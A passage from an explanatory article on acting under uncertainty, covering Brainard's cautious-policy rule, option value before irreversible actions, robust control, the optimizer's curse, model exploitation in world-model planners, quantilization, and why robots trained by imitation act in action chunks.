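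Sensor noise is another reason to use larger probes. Suppose the guest's uncertainty about k is normally distributed with s = 0.5, and the thermometer's random noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C. A one-unit turn reduces s only to 0.45, because the noise hides most of the effect, while an 8-unit turn reduces it to 0.12. Okun reports a similar argument by Edward Prescott, that the value of learning justifies larger actions than Brainard's rule does, though typically smaller ones than would be best under certainty.

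Few agents can calculate the best mix of steering and probing. According to *Adaptive dual control*, the exact solution is intractable, and many approximations start from a cautious controller and add a reward for improving its estimates. *Probabilistic control*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that the available approximations generally lose some of the essential features: caution, exploration and the value of future information.

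### Actions that cannot be undone

A cook can add salt to a soup but can't take it out. Suppose the soup needs 10 units of saltiness, and each spoonful of an unfamiliar salt adds either 0.5 or 1.5 units, with equal probability. If the cook adds 10 spoonfuls and then tastes, half the time the soup is 5 units short, which is easy to fix. The other half, it is 5 units too salty and can't be fixed, so the expected squared error is 12.5. Starting with 8 spoonfuls reduces this to 2. Starting with 6 reduces it to 0, because even the stronger salt can't overshoot, and the cook can taste and then add exactly the right amount.

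Eight spoonfuls was the best choice for a cook who couldn't taste the soup. If the cook can taste it along the way, it's better to start with less, because the taste will help the cook decide how much more to add. But the cook still has to add some salt first, since tasting unsalted soup doesn't reveal how strong the salt is.

Sometimes an agent can learn what it needs without acting. For example, a software agent is deciding whether to delete an old archive. The space is worth 10, but there is a 5% chance that someone still needs the files, in which case deleting them would do a net harm of 140. Deleting now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 140 = 2.5, which is better than never deleting. However, the agent could ask the files' owners and wait a week for the answer, which would reduce the value by 1. It would then delete the archive only if nobody needed it, for an expected value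 of 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

The chance to find out first is worth 7, before subtracting the loss from the delay. Economists call this the option value of waiting, and an agent that compares only "delete" with "never delete" leaves it out. More generally, let p be the probability that the action is a mistake, R the harm if it is, and c the loss from waiting for a reliable answer. Waiting is better than acting now if c is less than p·R.

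If the agent can move the archive to a recycle bin, the loss from a mistake might be only 2 instead of 140. Then p·R is 0.1, less than the loss from waiting, so the agent should delete first and restore the files if someone complains. Waiting is also pointless if no information will come. If nobody answers the agent's question, it loses 1 and faces the same choice a week later.

Inaction can also do irreversible harm, such as when a boiler stays off during a frost and a pipe bursts. Running the boiler preserves option value, because the householder can turn it off later but can't undo the damage.

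### When the agent misjudges its own uncertainty

Brainard's rule needs values for m and s, and an agent that is wrong about how its actions work may well be wrong about these too. Suppose the guest believes that s is 0.5 when it is really 1.5. The guest turns the dial by 8 units, and the expected squared error is 2² + 1.5² × 8² = 148, which is worse than doing nothing, even though the rule was meant to make the action cautious. Turning the dial by 8 units would have helped only if the true s were below about 1.22.

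The opposite mistake adds less to the loss in this example. A guest who believes that s is 1.5 when it is 0.5 turns the dial by 3.1 units and has an expected loss of 50 instead of the possible 20. Excessive doubt therefore adds 30 to the loss, compared with 79 for overconfidence. Overconfidence is also the more likely error when an agent has searched through many plans for the one with the best predicted effect, since the search tends to pick plans whose effects are overestimated.

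Getting the sign of the effect wrong is as harmful here as in a feedback loop. If the average effect is −1, the 8-unit turn raises the expected loss to 340, and a smaller turn in the same direction still raises it somewhat.

An agent that is unsure of the direction of an effect can include that doubt in the calculation. If one unit of turn changes the temperature by exactly 1 °C but the guest is only 90% sure of the direction, then m is 0.8, s is 0.6, and the best turn is 8 units. At 75% confidence, the best turn is 5 units, and a full 10-unit turn is only as good as doing nothing, since three times in four it removes an error of 10 °C and one time in four it doubles it. At 70% confidence, the guest still has good reason to turn the dial a little, but not to turn it the full 10 units without checking the result.

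### Planning for the worst case

Some economists object that policymakers rarely know these probabilities. They recommend robust control, a method from engineering that requires only a range of possible effects and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates the idea with a puzzle by the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker walks one mile into a dense forest from a straight road, falls asleep, and wakes up not knowing which direction the road is in. Walking one mile in any direction and then around a circle of one-mile radius centered on the starting point is certain to reach the road, but may take as much as 7.28 miles. The path with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.40 miles, and the hiker can choose it without assigning a probability to any direction.

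Barlevy applies this standard to Brainard's problem. The worst outcome always occurs at one end of the range, so the agent chooses u to make the errors at the two ends equal in size. If the effects range from k₁ to k₂ and both are positive, the solution is

u = 2g/(k₁ + k₂).

In the first house, where the effect lies between 0.5 and 1.5, a guest planning for the worst should turn the dial the full 10 units, which keeps the squared error to at most 25. Brainard's 8 units would give a lower average loss, but the squared error would reach 36 if the dial turned out to be weak. So in this case, planning for the worst leads to stronger action than minimising the average loss.

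If the range includes both positive and negative effects, the policy with the smallest worst-case error is to do nothing. The policy changes abruptly as the range widens. For effects between 0.01 and 1.99, the guest should turn the dial 10 units, with a worst error of 9.9 °C. For effects between −0.01 and 2.01, the guest shouldn't touch it, because a 10-unit turn could leave an error of 10.1 °C. A guest who follows this advice gives up a good chance of a warm room to avoid possibly adding a tenth of a degree to the error. Barlevy acknowledges that some may find this unappealing.

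He also reviews a broader complaint, that the worst case may be too unlikely to decide the policy. He answers that nobody can call it unlikely without the missing probabilities, and he concludes that the choice between the two methods is a matter of taste. That seems right for the lost hiker. It is less convincing for an agent that has performed similar actions many times, since its record gives it at least rough probabilities.

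### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, notes that a substantial body of later work has found exceptions to Brainard's advice to do less. One exception comes from uncertainty about how long disturbances last. Barlevy considers a controller that observes the last disturbance and has to offset whatever part of it carries over to the next step. Suppose that part is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The expected squared error is lowest when the controller offsets about 80%, which is more than the 60% average, because disturbances that fade slowly also pile up, so the same percentage error does more damage when the true figure is 90%.

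An agent with two goals may have to act more strongly on one and less strongly on the other. In another of Barlevy's examples, a central bank wants both steady output and low inflation but doesn't know how much output it must give up to reduce inflation. If it plans for the worst case, it assumes it must give up a lot, so it protects output more strongly and tolerates more inflation than it would if it were sure of a more favourable trade-off.

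Brainard's formula also assumes that the action's effect is independent of the disturbance, and Okun shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that businesses cut their investment, and that a dollar of government purchases has the same effect on the economy as a dollar of investment, but nobody knows the size of that effect, k. If the government does nothing, the economy shrinks by an unknown amount. If it raises its purchases by the amount of the cut, the two effects cancel whatever k is, so the government can remove all of the error provided that it knows the size of the cut and acts in time.

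## What goes wrong when an agent picks plans by its own untested predictions?

The government in Okun's example has only one measure to consider, but a planning agent usually predicts the results of many plans and carries out the one with the best prediction. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent that chooses this way should expect its chosen plan to do worse than predicted, even if its predictions are right on average.

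### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent compares ten options that are all worth 0. Its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no single prediction is biased. But the agent picks the option with the highest prediction, which usually has a large positive error. The highest of ten such predictions averages 1.54, so the agent expects to gain 1.54 on average but gains nothing.

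The more options the agent compares, the larger the errors it can find:

| Options compared | Average prediction for the chosen option | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0 |

The gap is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. With a spacing of 3, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the disappointment falls to 0.07. (The original paper had put the disappointment at a spacing of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

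### Discounting the predictions

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount each prediction before comparing them. Suppose the agent knows that the true values of such options vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and that its prediction errors have standard deviation σ. If both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of an option's value from its prediction V:

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (V − m).

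For example, if m is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the agent should halve every prediction. The highest of ten predictions now averages 2.18, and the option behind it is truly worth 1.09 on average, which matches the halved estimate. (Brainard's rule shrinks the size of an action for a similar reason.)

When all the predictions are equally reliable, the discount shrinks them by the same fraction, so it doesn't change which option ranks first. It can still change what the agent does if one alternative is to do nothing, because a plan's discounted benefit may no longer outweigh its downsides.

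When some predictions are more reliable than others, the discount can also change how the plans rank. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50 coins, and its label is almost exact. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those nine labels is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins, so someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than someone who picks the reliably labeled box.

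The repair works only if the agent has the right prior, meaning the right m and τ. Suppose the agent believes τ is 2 when it is really 0.5. With σ at 1, it multiplies each prediction by 0.8 instead of 0.2. After comparing ten options, it expects to gain 1.38 but gains 0.34. Without any discount it would have expected 1.72, so discounting with the wrong prior removes only about a quarter of the disappointment. One reader of the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. This problem is serious for an agent in unfamiliar surroundings, because it has little experience to base a prior on.

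### How prediction errors grow with the length of a plan

Many AI agents plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. To predict the result of a ten-action plan, the agent runs the model ten times, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. Any error in the first prediction therefore affects all the later ones.

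Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on how far the error can grow when the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions. Let Δ be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let K be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. After each step, the old error is at most K times as large, and the new prediction adds at most Δ. After n steps the total error is therefore at most

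Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

If a model of a robot's position is off by up to 1 cm per step, the limit on the total error after 50 steps is about 10 cm for K = 0.9, 50 cm for K = 1 and 11.6 m for K = 1.1. The calculation resembles the earlier one for random disturbances, but model errors can add up faster because they may point in the same direction at every step, while random disturbances partly cancel. Asadi and colleagues show that the error can reach the limit when the model is deterministic and linear.

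Other bounds concern the value of a plan instead of the predicted state. The best known is the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its error as growing with the square of the plan's length, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as growing in proportion to the length. Much of the difference depends on whether the error is measured in total reward or as a share of the reward available. Suppose an agent can earn one point of reward per step, the model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a plan earns nothing after that. A 100-step plan then loses about 5 points on average and a 200-step plan about 20, four times as many. As a share of the points available, the loss only doubles, from 5% to 10%.

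These figures slightly overstate the loss, because they count further errors in plans that have already gone wrong. With a 1% chance of error per step, adding the chances over 200 steps gives 200%, but the actual chance of at least one error is 87%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a version of the lemma in which the loss grows more slowly than the model's error, and shows that no tighter bound is possible.

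The *Note on Loss Functions* also argues that bad predictions are often due more to how models are trained than to errors accumulating over time. Suppose a ball rolls left or right at a fork with equal probability. A model trained to minimise its average squared distance from the truth will predict that the ball goes straight ahead, where it never goes, and every later prediction will start from that impossible position. Predicting a 50% chance of each direction would avoid this.

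*On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates errors in predicted states from errors in predicted rewards. An error in a predicted reward affects only that step, but an error in a predicted state also leads the agent to choose its next simulated action for the wrong state. The paper's bound is finite only if this feedback between wrong states and wrong actions dies out.

All these bounds require the model to be accurate either everywhere or in the states that the chosen plan reaches. Engineers usually measure the model's average error on recorded data. A low average doesn't guarantee either kind of accuracy, because the planner chooses which states to visit after training and may choose ones where the model is inaccurate.

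### When more search makes a plan worse

Suppose a navigation app's map contains a bridge that doesn't exist. A driver who takes random turns would seldom come near it, but the app recommends it to nearly everyone who needs to cross the river there, because it appears to shorten the journey. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the term "model exploitation" for this tendency of a search to select errors that look like advantages. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to plans that could never succeed in the real environment.

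Picking plans by untested predictions can be worse than the simple optimizer's curse. When all predictions are equally reliable, comparing more options makes the chosen one fall further short of its prediction, but doesn't make it a worse choice. When a few predictions are badly wrong, comparing more options can make the choice worse. Suppose the agent predicts 99% of options exactly, and their values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% look worth 10 but are worth 0.

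| Options compared | Average predicted value of the choice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

At first, searching more options improves the result because the agent finds better ordinary ones. Beyond about 20 options, it mostly finds options it has misjudged, and an agent that looks only at its predictions cannot tell that anything has changed.

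Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found the same pattern in real planners in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. In one of their tasks, Wall, a simulated agent has to go through a door to get from one room to another. A world model, DINO-WM, predicts what the camera will show after each block of five actions, and each plan has five blocks. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results look most like an image of the goal, samples 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

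Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round of search. The success rate over 148 problems rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when they extended the search to 60 rounds. Meanwhile, the predicted results kept improving. Of the 122 problems that the planner solved at some point in the first 30 rounds, its plan at round 30 failed on 64.

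They also measured how much of the predicted difference between two candidate plans appeared when they carried out the plans. The average fell from 85% in round 10 to 44% in round 20, so by then the planner was choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors.

The errors on Wall came from the training data, in which the images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how much an action changes the position, although its error on test data looked normal. As a result, the planner chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate of the final plan rose to 82%.

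Limiting the size of the actions helped much less. It raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it slightly on two other tasks. In one of these, where a robot arm moves a cube, nearly all the actions were already within the normal range. The failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

The problem affects only some planners. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search, while the other six lost at most 8%. The tasks were all fairly simple simulations, so these results show that exploitation happens in current systems but not how common it would be elsewhere.

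An agent can't reliably detect a bad plan by consulting the same model again. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance. The imagined end of a failing plan also looked realistic, because the planner had selected it for resembling the goal. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend testing the planner beforehand on about 50 problems, by carrying out its plan after every round and counting how many problems it solves but later fails. Feedback gathered in advance like this helps only if the later problems resemble the test problems.

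### What an agent's competence implies about its model

If an agent already succeeds at many tasks, it may seem safe to assume that its predictions are good. *General agents contain world models* proves a precise version of this idea. The theorem considers goals with up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one". An agent has failure rate δ if, for each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

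√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, before pressing a button 100 times, an agent must bet either that a lamp will light at most k times or that it will light more than k times. An agent that chooses well will switch bets when k is close to 100P, so its choices reveal roughly what P, the chance that a press lights the lamp, is. This holds even if the agent has no separate part that makes predictions.

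The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent fully observes the current state, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent also needs goals with more than one step. The paper proves that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate results while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe their environment only partly and to agents with a narrower range of skills.

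*General agents contain world models* recovered fairly accurate models of a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The models' average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater length n.

However, the theorem is a poor reason to trust unchecked plans. The agent in the theorem observes the state after every action, so its success may depend on correcting mistakes along the way. The theorem also proves only that a model exists, and the paper acknowledges that the agent might not use it to plan.

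The bound also doesn't rule out harmful errors. An agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 50 steps can misjudge the probability of an event by as much as 10.6 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. If a plan needs ten such events in a row, an agent that puts each at 60.6% overestimates the plan's chance of success about sevenfold. For an event with a probability of 1%, such as a gripper dropping a glass, the error can be 2.1 points, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The bound rules this out only if the agent has the same failure rate on goals of more than about 220 steps. Rare events matter most when an agent can't undo them, and its general competence gives less information about them than about common events.

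### Planning again after each look

In model predictive control (MPC), the agent replans after carrying out only the first part of each plan, so prediction errors have less time to grow. With the 1 cm error and K = 1.1 from before, the prediction error reaches at most about 6 cm if the agent looks every 5 steps, compared with up to 11.6 m after 50 steps without looking.

Carrying out only part of each plan also protects against a wrong model. Suppose a robot moves twice as far as its model predicts, so when it plans to move 10 cm, it moves 20. If it carries out whole plans, it overshoots a target 10 cm away by 10 cm, overshoots by the same distance on the way back, and never arrives. If it carries out a quarter of each plan before looking again, it halves the remaining distance each time.

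In Tian and colleagues' experiments, replanning raised success from 64% to 70% on the cube task and from 77% to 85% on another two-room task. On Wall, the first plan solved 54% of the problems and a second plan brought the total to 88%, but in that test the planner also stopped each search after 10 rounds, before its plans got worse. Replanning doesn't change the search, which can exploit the same prediction errors again from the new starting point.

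MPC requires the agent to observe and compute more often, so it doesn't help when observations are unavailable or arrive too late. It also can't undo the first part of a plan, which may already have done the damage.

If its plans are short, the agent may miss benefits that come later. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall and the door is ten steps to the left. An agent that plans five steps ahead finds only routes that end further from the goal than it is now, so it stays where it is. It needs either a longer plan or a good estimate of how valuable it is to be near the door, and that estimate is another prediction that can be wrong.

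### Penalising doubtful predictions

Another remedy is to penalize plans whose predictions look unreliable. Engineers often train several models and lower a plan's score when the models predict different results for it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such disagreement is a sign that the plan may lead outside the range of the training data.

Penalizing disagreement among models doesn't catch mistakes that the models share. With a penalty based on disagreement among five models, the planner's final plan solved 61% of the Wall problems, compared with 39% without the penalty. The corrected model achieved 82%. All five models probably learned from the same wrong positions, in which case they would often have agreed on the same wrong prediction.

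Tian and colleagues instead penalise plans that are inconsistent with their own predictions. They train a small network to estimate, from two successive states, the total movement that the actions between them should have produced. If the planned actions add up to a different movement, the plan gets a lower score. This raised success on Wall to 76% and added at most about 3% to planning time on the tasks they timed. But it did not significantly improve the six planners that had rarely lost solved problems, and some of them did worse with it. For example, success on a maze task fell from 100% to 92%.

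A pessimistic planner may reject good plans because they are unfamiliar. It also learns less, because it avoids the states where new observations would improve its model most. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) takes the opposite approach and retrains the model on the corrected results of the plans the planner proposes. *PROWL* (2026) searches for actions whose results the model predicts badly and trains the model on those. Both methods should make later plans safer, but they require finding out what the bad plans really do, preferably in a simulator.

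### Limiting the search on purpose

The simplest way to limit exploitation is to stop searching early. On Wall, stopping after 11 rounds would have given 56% instead of 39%. But the agent needs earlier tests to know when to stop, and it gives up any better plan that a longer search would have found.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more general method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as an error-tolerant framework for agents. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those people have taken in similar situations. It ranks them by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, for example the best 10%.

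In the earlier example, 1% of options look worth 10 but are worth nothing. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks one of them 10% of the time, and its choices are worth 1.6 on average, slightly more than the best result in the table. With q = 1%, it picks only these misjudged options and gains nothing. So the method works only if q is well above the share of options that the agent badly misjudges, and the agent may not know that share.

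Quantilization also limits harm that the agent can't predict at all. Picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an action drawn from that collection. If one in a million of the original actions causes a disaster, each action by a quantilizer with q = 10% has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one. Over 10,000 actions, this can still add up to a risk of nearly 10%. The guarantee also gives little protection if the original actions were dangerous.

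*Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, describes the method as trading some capability for safety. The loss is large for tasks that need an unusual solution. If only one ordinary action in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 10% has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking it on each attempt, even if it predicts the value of every action perfectly.

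## How long can a robot act before it must look again?

A quantilizer chooses among actions that people have taken before. Many robots follow people even more closely and copy their actions without searching for a plan. In this approach, called imitation learning, an operator steers the robot by remote control, perhaps fifty or two hundred times, while a computer records the camera images and the operator's commands. A neural network then learns to produce the operator's command from the image. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a policy π to make the recorded actions as likely as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a_t | o_t) over all recorded observations o_t and the actions a_t that followed them.

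Such recordings contain few mistakes. A careful driver rarely comes close to the kerb, so the recordings hardly show how to steer away from one. A car trained on them will eventually drift a little, and its camera will then show a view for which the car has no good example. It steers worse there, drifts further, and reaches even less familiar places. Researchers call this compounding error. Unlike in the one-variable system, where errors came from outside and feedback removed them, the policy's own responses add to the error here, so looking more often can make things worse.

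*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, DAgger. Engineers let the learned policy control the robot, ask the expert what the right action would have been in each state the robot reached, add the answers to the training data, and train again. This is expensive because the expert has to return for every round.

### Why robots act in chunks

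Most robot developers now use a simpler method, training a network π(a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+k−1} | o_t) to predict the operator's next k actions from a single observation. The robot carries out all or the first part of this sequence, called an action chunk, before it uses a new image. Nearly every large robot-training project has worked this way since two systems introduced the practice in 2023, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). Some robots act for as long as a second without using a new image.

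Robots that copy people usually succeed more often as they carry out more of each chunk before looking again, up to some intermediate length, after which their success rate falls. This is puzzling because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the best robots in reinforcement learning and model predictive control replan as fast as they can. The same pattern appears in simulators that pause while the network computes, so computing time can't fully explain it. On a real robot, though, computing time could account for part of the benefit, because a chunk keeps the arm moving while the network works out the next one.

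### Surroundings that damp errors

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation from control theory. Their condition concerns the environment by itself, without any feedback. Suppose two copies of a robot start in states x_1 and x_1′ and carry out action sequences u and u′. The environment damps deviations if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, at every step t,

‖x_t − x_t′‖ ≤ C·ρ^(t−1)·‖x_1 − x_1′‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·‖u_k − u_k′‖,

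where the sum runs over the earlier steps k. A difference in the starting state or in any one action may grow at first, by a factor of up to C, but its effect must then fade at the rate ρ. Robot arms often come close to this because their built-in motor controllers pull them towards the commanded position.

A learner's errors can grow exponentially even in such forgiving surroundings. In earlier work, Simchowitz and others showed that in some cases this happens to every smooth policy of a common type that picks each action from the current state alone, even though the expert it copies corrects errors.

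A small example shows how this happens and why chunks help. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% a step if left alone, and the expert's corrections halve it each step. The learner has seen almost no deviations, so it wrongly pushes the robot further off course, by 0.2 times the deviation. If the learner looks at every step, the deviation grows by 10% a step (0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1).

Now suppose the robot plans in chunks, as if its response worked as well as the expert's. It predicts that the deviation will halve at each step, so the pushes in a chunk are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, times the deviation at the start of the chunk. After a chunk of ℓ steps, the true deviation is 1.5·0.9^ℓ − 0.5·0.5^ℓ times its starting size.

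| Steps per chunk | Deviation after one chunk | Deviation after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | about 300 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The policy responds in the wrong direction at every chunk length. With chunks of four steps or more, it responds rarely enough for the environment to undo the damage between responses.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds generally once the chunk length satisfies

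ℓ > log(poly(L, C)) / log(1/ρ),

where L limits how sharply the policy's actions change with the state and poly(L, C) is some polynomial in L and C. The robot's total error is then at most a constant times the error it makes on the expert's own states, however long the task lasts. If the polynomial came to 10, the robot would need chunks of 22 steps at ρ = 0.9 and 230 steps at ρ = 0.99. Raising it to 100 only doubles these lengths. The length therefore depends far more on how fast the surroundings damp errors than on how badly the policy overreacts.

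The condition applies to the actions the robot carries out, so predicting twenty actions and carrying out only one gives no protection. The policy's implicit model of the environment can be wrong, as it is in the example, as long as the policy's responses would bring deviations under control if the model were right.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. The success rate rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks of actions before looking again, while the number of actions the network predicted mattered much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose errors grow when nothing corrects them, chunking made performance far worse.

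### Recording how an expert recovers

If deviations in the example grew by 10% a step when left alone, instead of shrinking, the same policy would fail at every chunk length. It would multiply the deviation by 1.3 in a single step and by 3.5 in a chunk of ten. When deviations grow on their own like this, no learning method can avoid exponential error in the theoretical worst case if it learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations.

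Adding the missing corrections to the recordings can help. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a small random error to each of the expert's actions before the robot carries it out. The robot drifts slightly off course, and the recordings capture the expert bringing it back. The learned policy's mistakes will also affect the robot through its actions, so the noise pushes the robot mostly in the directions those mistakes will push it later.

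Suppose the noise has size σ, the task has T steps, and the average squared training error, summed over the task, is J. The robot's total squared error is then at most T·J/σ², up to constant factors. The error can grow in proportion to the length of the task, but no longer exponentially. The noise has to stay below a limit set by how smoothly the environment and the policies behave.

The recording must contain the action the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot carried out. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions ruined performance at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved it. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise, because a robot under constant disturbance follows a slightly different path from an undisturbed one. Such data, collected once, did about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger's repeated rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random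 noise may be undesirable for very dexterous robots.

### Replaying the choices of someone who could see

Chunks can also cause errors when a robot learns which recorded actions earn the most reward, instead of copying them all. Suppose a warehouse robot must step forward before its operator can see whether a cart is waiting. In 1% of the recordings there is a cart, and the operator drops the parcel into it, which always works. In the rest, the operator carries the parcel by hand, which works nine times in ten. A learner that compares whole chunks finds that "step, drop" always worked, so it chooses that chunk and carries it out without looking. It then drops the parcel on the floor whenever there is no cart, which is 99 times in 100.

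*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) defines two conditions that measure this danger. Both compare what happened in the recordings with what would happen if the robot replayed the recorded actions without looking. They measure the difference with the total variation distance D_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Recordings are weakly open-loop consistent, with tolerance ε, if blind replay changes the overall distribution of states and actions by at most ε at each step of the chunk. They are strongly consistent if the states that follow each individual chunk also pass the test. For every chunk a that was recorded after state s_t, and every step j within it,

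D_TV( T(s_{t+j} | s_t, a), P_D(s_{t+j} | s_t, a) ) ≤ ε,

where T gives the states that follow when the robot carries out a without looking, and P_D gives the states that followed a in the recordings.

The warehouse recordings pass the weak test with an ε of about 0.02, because the misleading chunk is too rare to affect the overall distribution much. They fail the strong test badly, because a cart was there every time the operator performed "step, drop" but is there only 1% of the time when the robot does it without looking, a difference of 0.99.

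Li and colleagues prove that weak consistency alone allows a learned chunk policy to be very poor, even if the recordings include the best possible chunks. If the recordings are strongly consistent, include those chunks, and the same holds for recordings of the best policy, the learned policy loses at most

3ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h))

compared with the best policy that looks at every step. Here h is the chunk length and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.99, ten-step chunks and at most one point of reward per step, the highest possible total is 100. An ε of 0.001 then guarantees a loss of at most about 3, but an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 31, so the guarantee is useful only when blind replay changes very little.

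The warehouse robot could avoid its mistake by carrying out only the first action of its chunk and then looking again. It would see that there was no cart and carry the parcel. Li and colleagues build a method on this idea, in which the robot evaluates long chunks but acts in shorter ones. They also give conditions under which looking again after every action comes close to the best possible result, even where carrying out whole chunks does badly.

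### Failure with unlimited data

Policies that look at every step may simply need more demonstrations. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed the limit on demonstrations by writing a program that performs tasks on a simulated robot arm roughly as a person would, with smooth movements through random waypoints, varied grips and occasional mistakes that it then corrects. The program produces up to 200,000 steps a second, so the policies could always train on new demonstrations.

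On two tasks, policies that acted in chunks of 25 steps, or half a second, worked, while policies that looked at every step almost completely failed. The policies that failed had enough data, and they couldn't have memorised a small set of examples.

One explanation is that people giving demonstrations act partly from memory, so the current view alone doesn't determine what they do next. Suppose an operator pauses for a second above a cup before grasping it. At 50 steps a second, the camera shows the same picture 50 times, and the operator stays still after all but one of them. A policy that picks the most common action for each picture will wait there forever. But about half of the 25-step chunks that start during the pause include the beginning of the grasp. Researchers call such demonstrations non-Markovian, meaning that the next action depends on more than the present state.

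To test this, Park and Levine changed the program so that it made a new plan at every step, which removed the dependence on earlier steps. The gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close. They also tried a policy that picks one action at every step based on a state 0 to 9 steps old, with the delay chosen at random. On the one task where they tested it, this policy closed much of the gap but still did worse than acting in chunks.

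Park and Levine take the second result as a sign that compounding error can't be the whole explanation, because a delayed policy still chooses a new action at every step. That inference seems weaker than it looks, because a delay can reduce compounding error as well as capture the operator's memory. In the example with the wrong response of 0.2, suppose the robot always uses the third action of a chunk it planned two steps earlier. Its push is then only 0.05 times the deviation at that earlier step, and since 0.9 + 0.05 is below 1, the error dies out.

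### What an old image adds

Lazzati and colleagues found a similar effect with human demonstrations. They used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and trained a policy to predict 20 actions from one image. The policy predicted the operator's action more accurately from an image up to 17 steps old than from the current one, and most accurately from an image 10 steps old. If the operators had responded only to what they saw at that moment, the current image would have been at least as informative as any earlier one.

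Lazzati and colleagues then ran policies that chose one action at a time from an image a fixed number of steps old. Averaged over the 90 tasks, these delayed policies did as well as chunks or better. They lacked the smoothness of planning several actions together and made no fewer decisions, so neither of these popular explanations can account for the success of chunks on these tasks. They also reject the idea that predicting many actions mainly helps by teaching the network to interpret images better.

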